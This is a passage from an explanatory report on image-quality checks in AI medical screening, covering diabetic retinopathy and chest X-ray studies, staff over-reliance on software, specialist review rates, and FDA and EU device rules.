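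To measure how restoration affects diagnosis, a study would have to compare the same patients' original and restored images with an independent diagnosis, and count the lesions that restoration removed and those it added. Such reading studies need a lot of expert time. Their results also apply mainly to the task and scanner settings tested, so a program that preserves liver tumours might still erase small fractures.

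Restoration can also let an inadequate image pass the gate if the gate checks it only after the repair. The repaired image has smooth areas and sharp edges, but the lost information is still missing. It is safer to check the original image first and keep it available to the clinician.

### What staff can repair and what they can miss

Clinicians can respond to a poor image in ways that software alone cannot. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, at least one eye was ungradable in 31.0% of patients without pupil-widening drops and in 11.4% after drops. In India, staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops if all of them were ungradable. Duggal and colleagues had patients sit in darkened rooms for at least two minutes so that their pupils widened naturally. In *Fundus camera and artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy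 screening*, a Brazilian study from 2026, a specialist looked at pictures of the front of the eye to see whether a clouded lens had made the retinal photograph unreadable.

*Using Convolutional Neural Networks for the Classification of Suboptimal Chest Radiographs* (2025) reports that the main reasons for rejecting chest X-rays are poor positioning, for example when a shoulder blade covers part of the lung, and a badly set beam area. Staff can correct these problems by repeating the X-ray, but denoising software cannot recover parts of the lung that the image doesn't show.

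Staff may also rely on an automatic quality check that doesn't work. Krogh and colleagues told the practices that the software would detect poor photographs, but also trained staff to judge quality themselves. A few staff left the judgement to the software, so when it gave no warning, the photograph seemed acceptable. The camera displayed each new photograph for only two seconds. Staff had to reopen it to look at it properly, and some probably skipped this step.

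Staff could also work around a gate. If a program gives no result for a patient because one eye is unreadable, someone might upload the good eye's photographs twice to get a result. Anyone reading the record later could conclude that the unreadable eye was healthy.

Specialist review is not a complete safeguard either. In the larger Thai study, regional retina specialists reviewed every image after the software had read it. Their sensitivity was 84.8%, compared with 91.4% for the software, and specificity was almost identical. The specialists could still catch some of the software's errors if they missed different patients than the software did. A clinic gets less protection if specialists see only positive results, because nobody reviews the false negatives.

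One compromise is to review negative results from images that barely passed the quality check. In the Danish study, 58 of the software's 291 negative results came from ungradable photographs, and two of those were wrong. Calling back those patients would have found one missed case for every 29 photographs, compared with one for every 78 among the other negatives. The counts are tiny, but a clinic might use rates like these to decide which negative results a specialist should review.

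### What US and EU rules ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some health software as medical devices, including software that diagnoses retinopathy. When it authorised IDx-DR in 2018, it created a device class for such products, and the conditions for that class are now in 21 CFR 886.1100. Manufacturers must test how much the results vary with the camera and the person using it. They must also train users to take good images, test whether the training works, and warn users about conditions that affect image quality. The regulation doesn't set a maximum refusal rate or require a test with combined faults.

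The FDA's broader recommendations aren't binding. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, covers a product from design to use, including validation, usability and a short public description of the model. MedTech Dive reports that the draft advises manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance after sale, because changes in patients or input data can make a model less accurate. The FDA doesn't usually require such a plan for devices that reach the US market because they resemble an existing one, as most do. It can require one for new kinds of device and for those in the highest risk class.

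Manufacturers also need a way to change a product after approval, for example to support a new camera. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), since replaced by an August 2025 version, describes how they can get planned changes approved in advance. A hospital that wants a more lenient gate has a similar problem, since a new threshold changes both the refusal rate and the accuracy on accepted images. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a notice from the US law firm Fenwick, describes the agency's later request for comments on how to measure such products in use.

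In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) requires manufacturers to collect data on their products throughout their time on the market and to act on what they find. They must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days, and any significant rise in less serious ones. The EU's AI Act adds duties that don't yet apply to medical devices. High-risk systems will have to cope as well as possible with errors and faults in their surroundings, and the people overseeing them must be able to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on the output. Neither law specifies how a manufacturer should test a device on images that are dark, blurred and noisy at once.

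Incident reports are a weak way to find errors caused by poor images. US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause them. But software that classifies a blurred retinal photograph as healthy may be working as designed, and the patient may not notice any loss of sight for years. Someone would then have to find the old photograph, recognise that it was too poor to read, and connect it to the missed diagnosis. A low number of reports is therefore little evidence that such errors are rare. The Danish study found the five false negatives only because every patient in the analysis had a second examination, regardless of the software's result.
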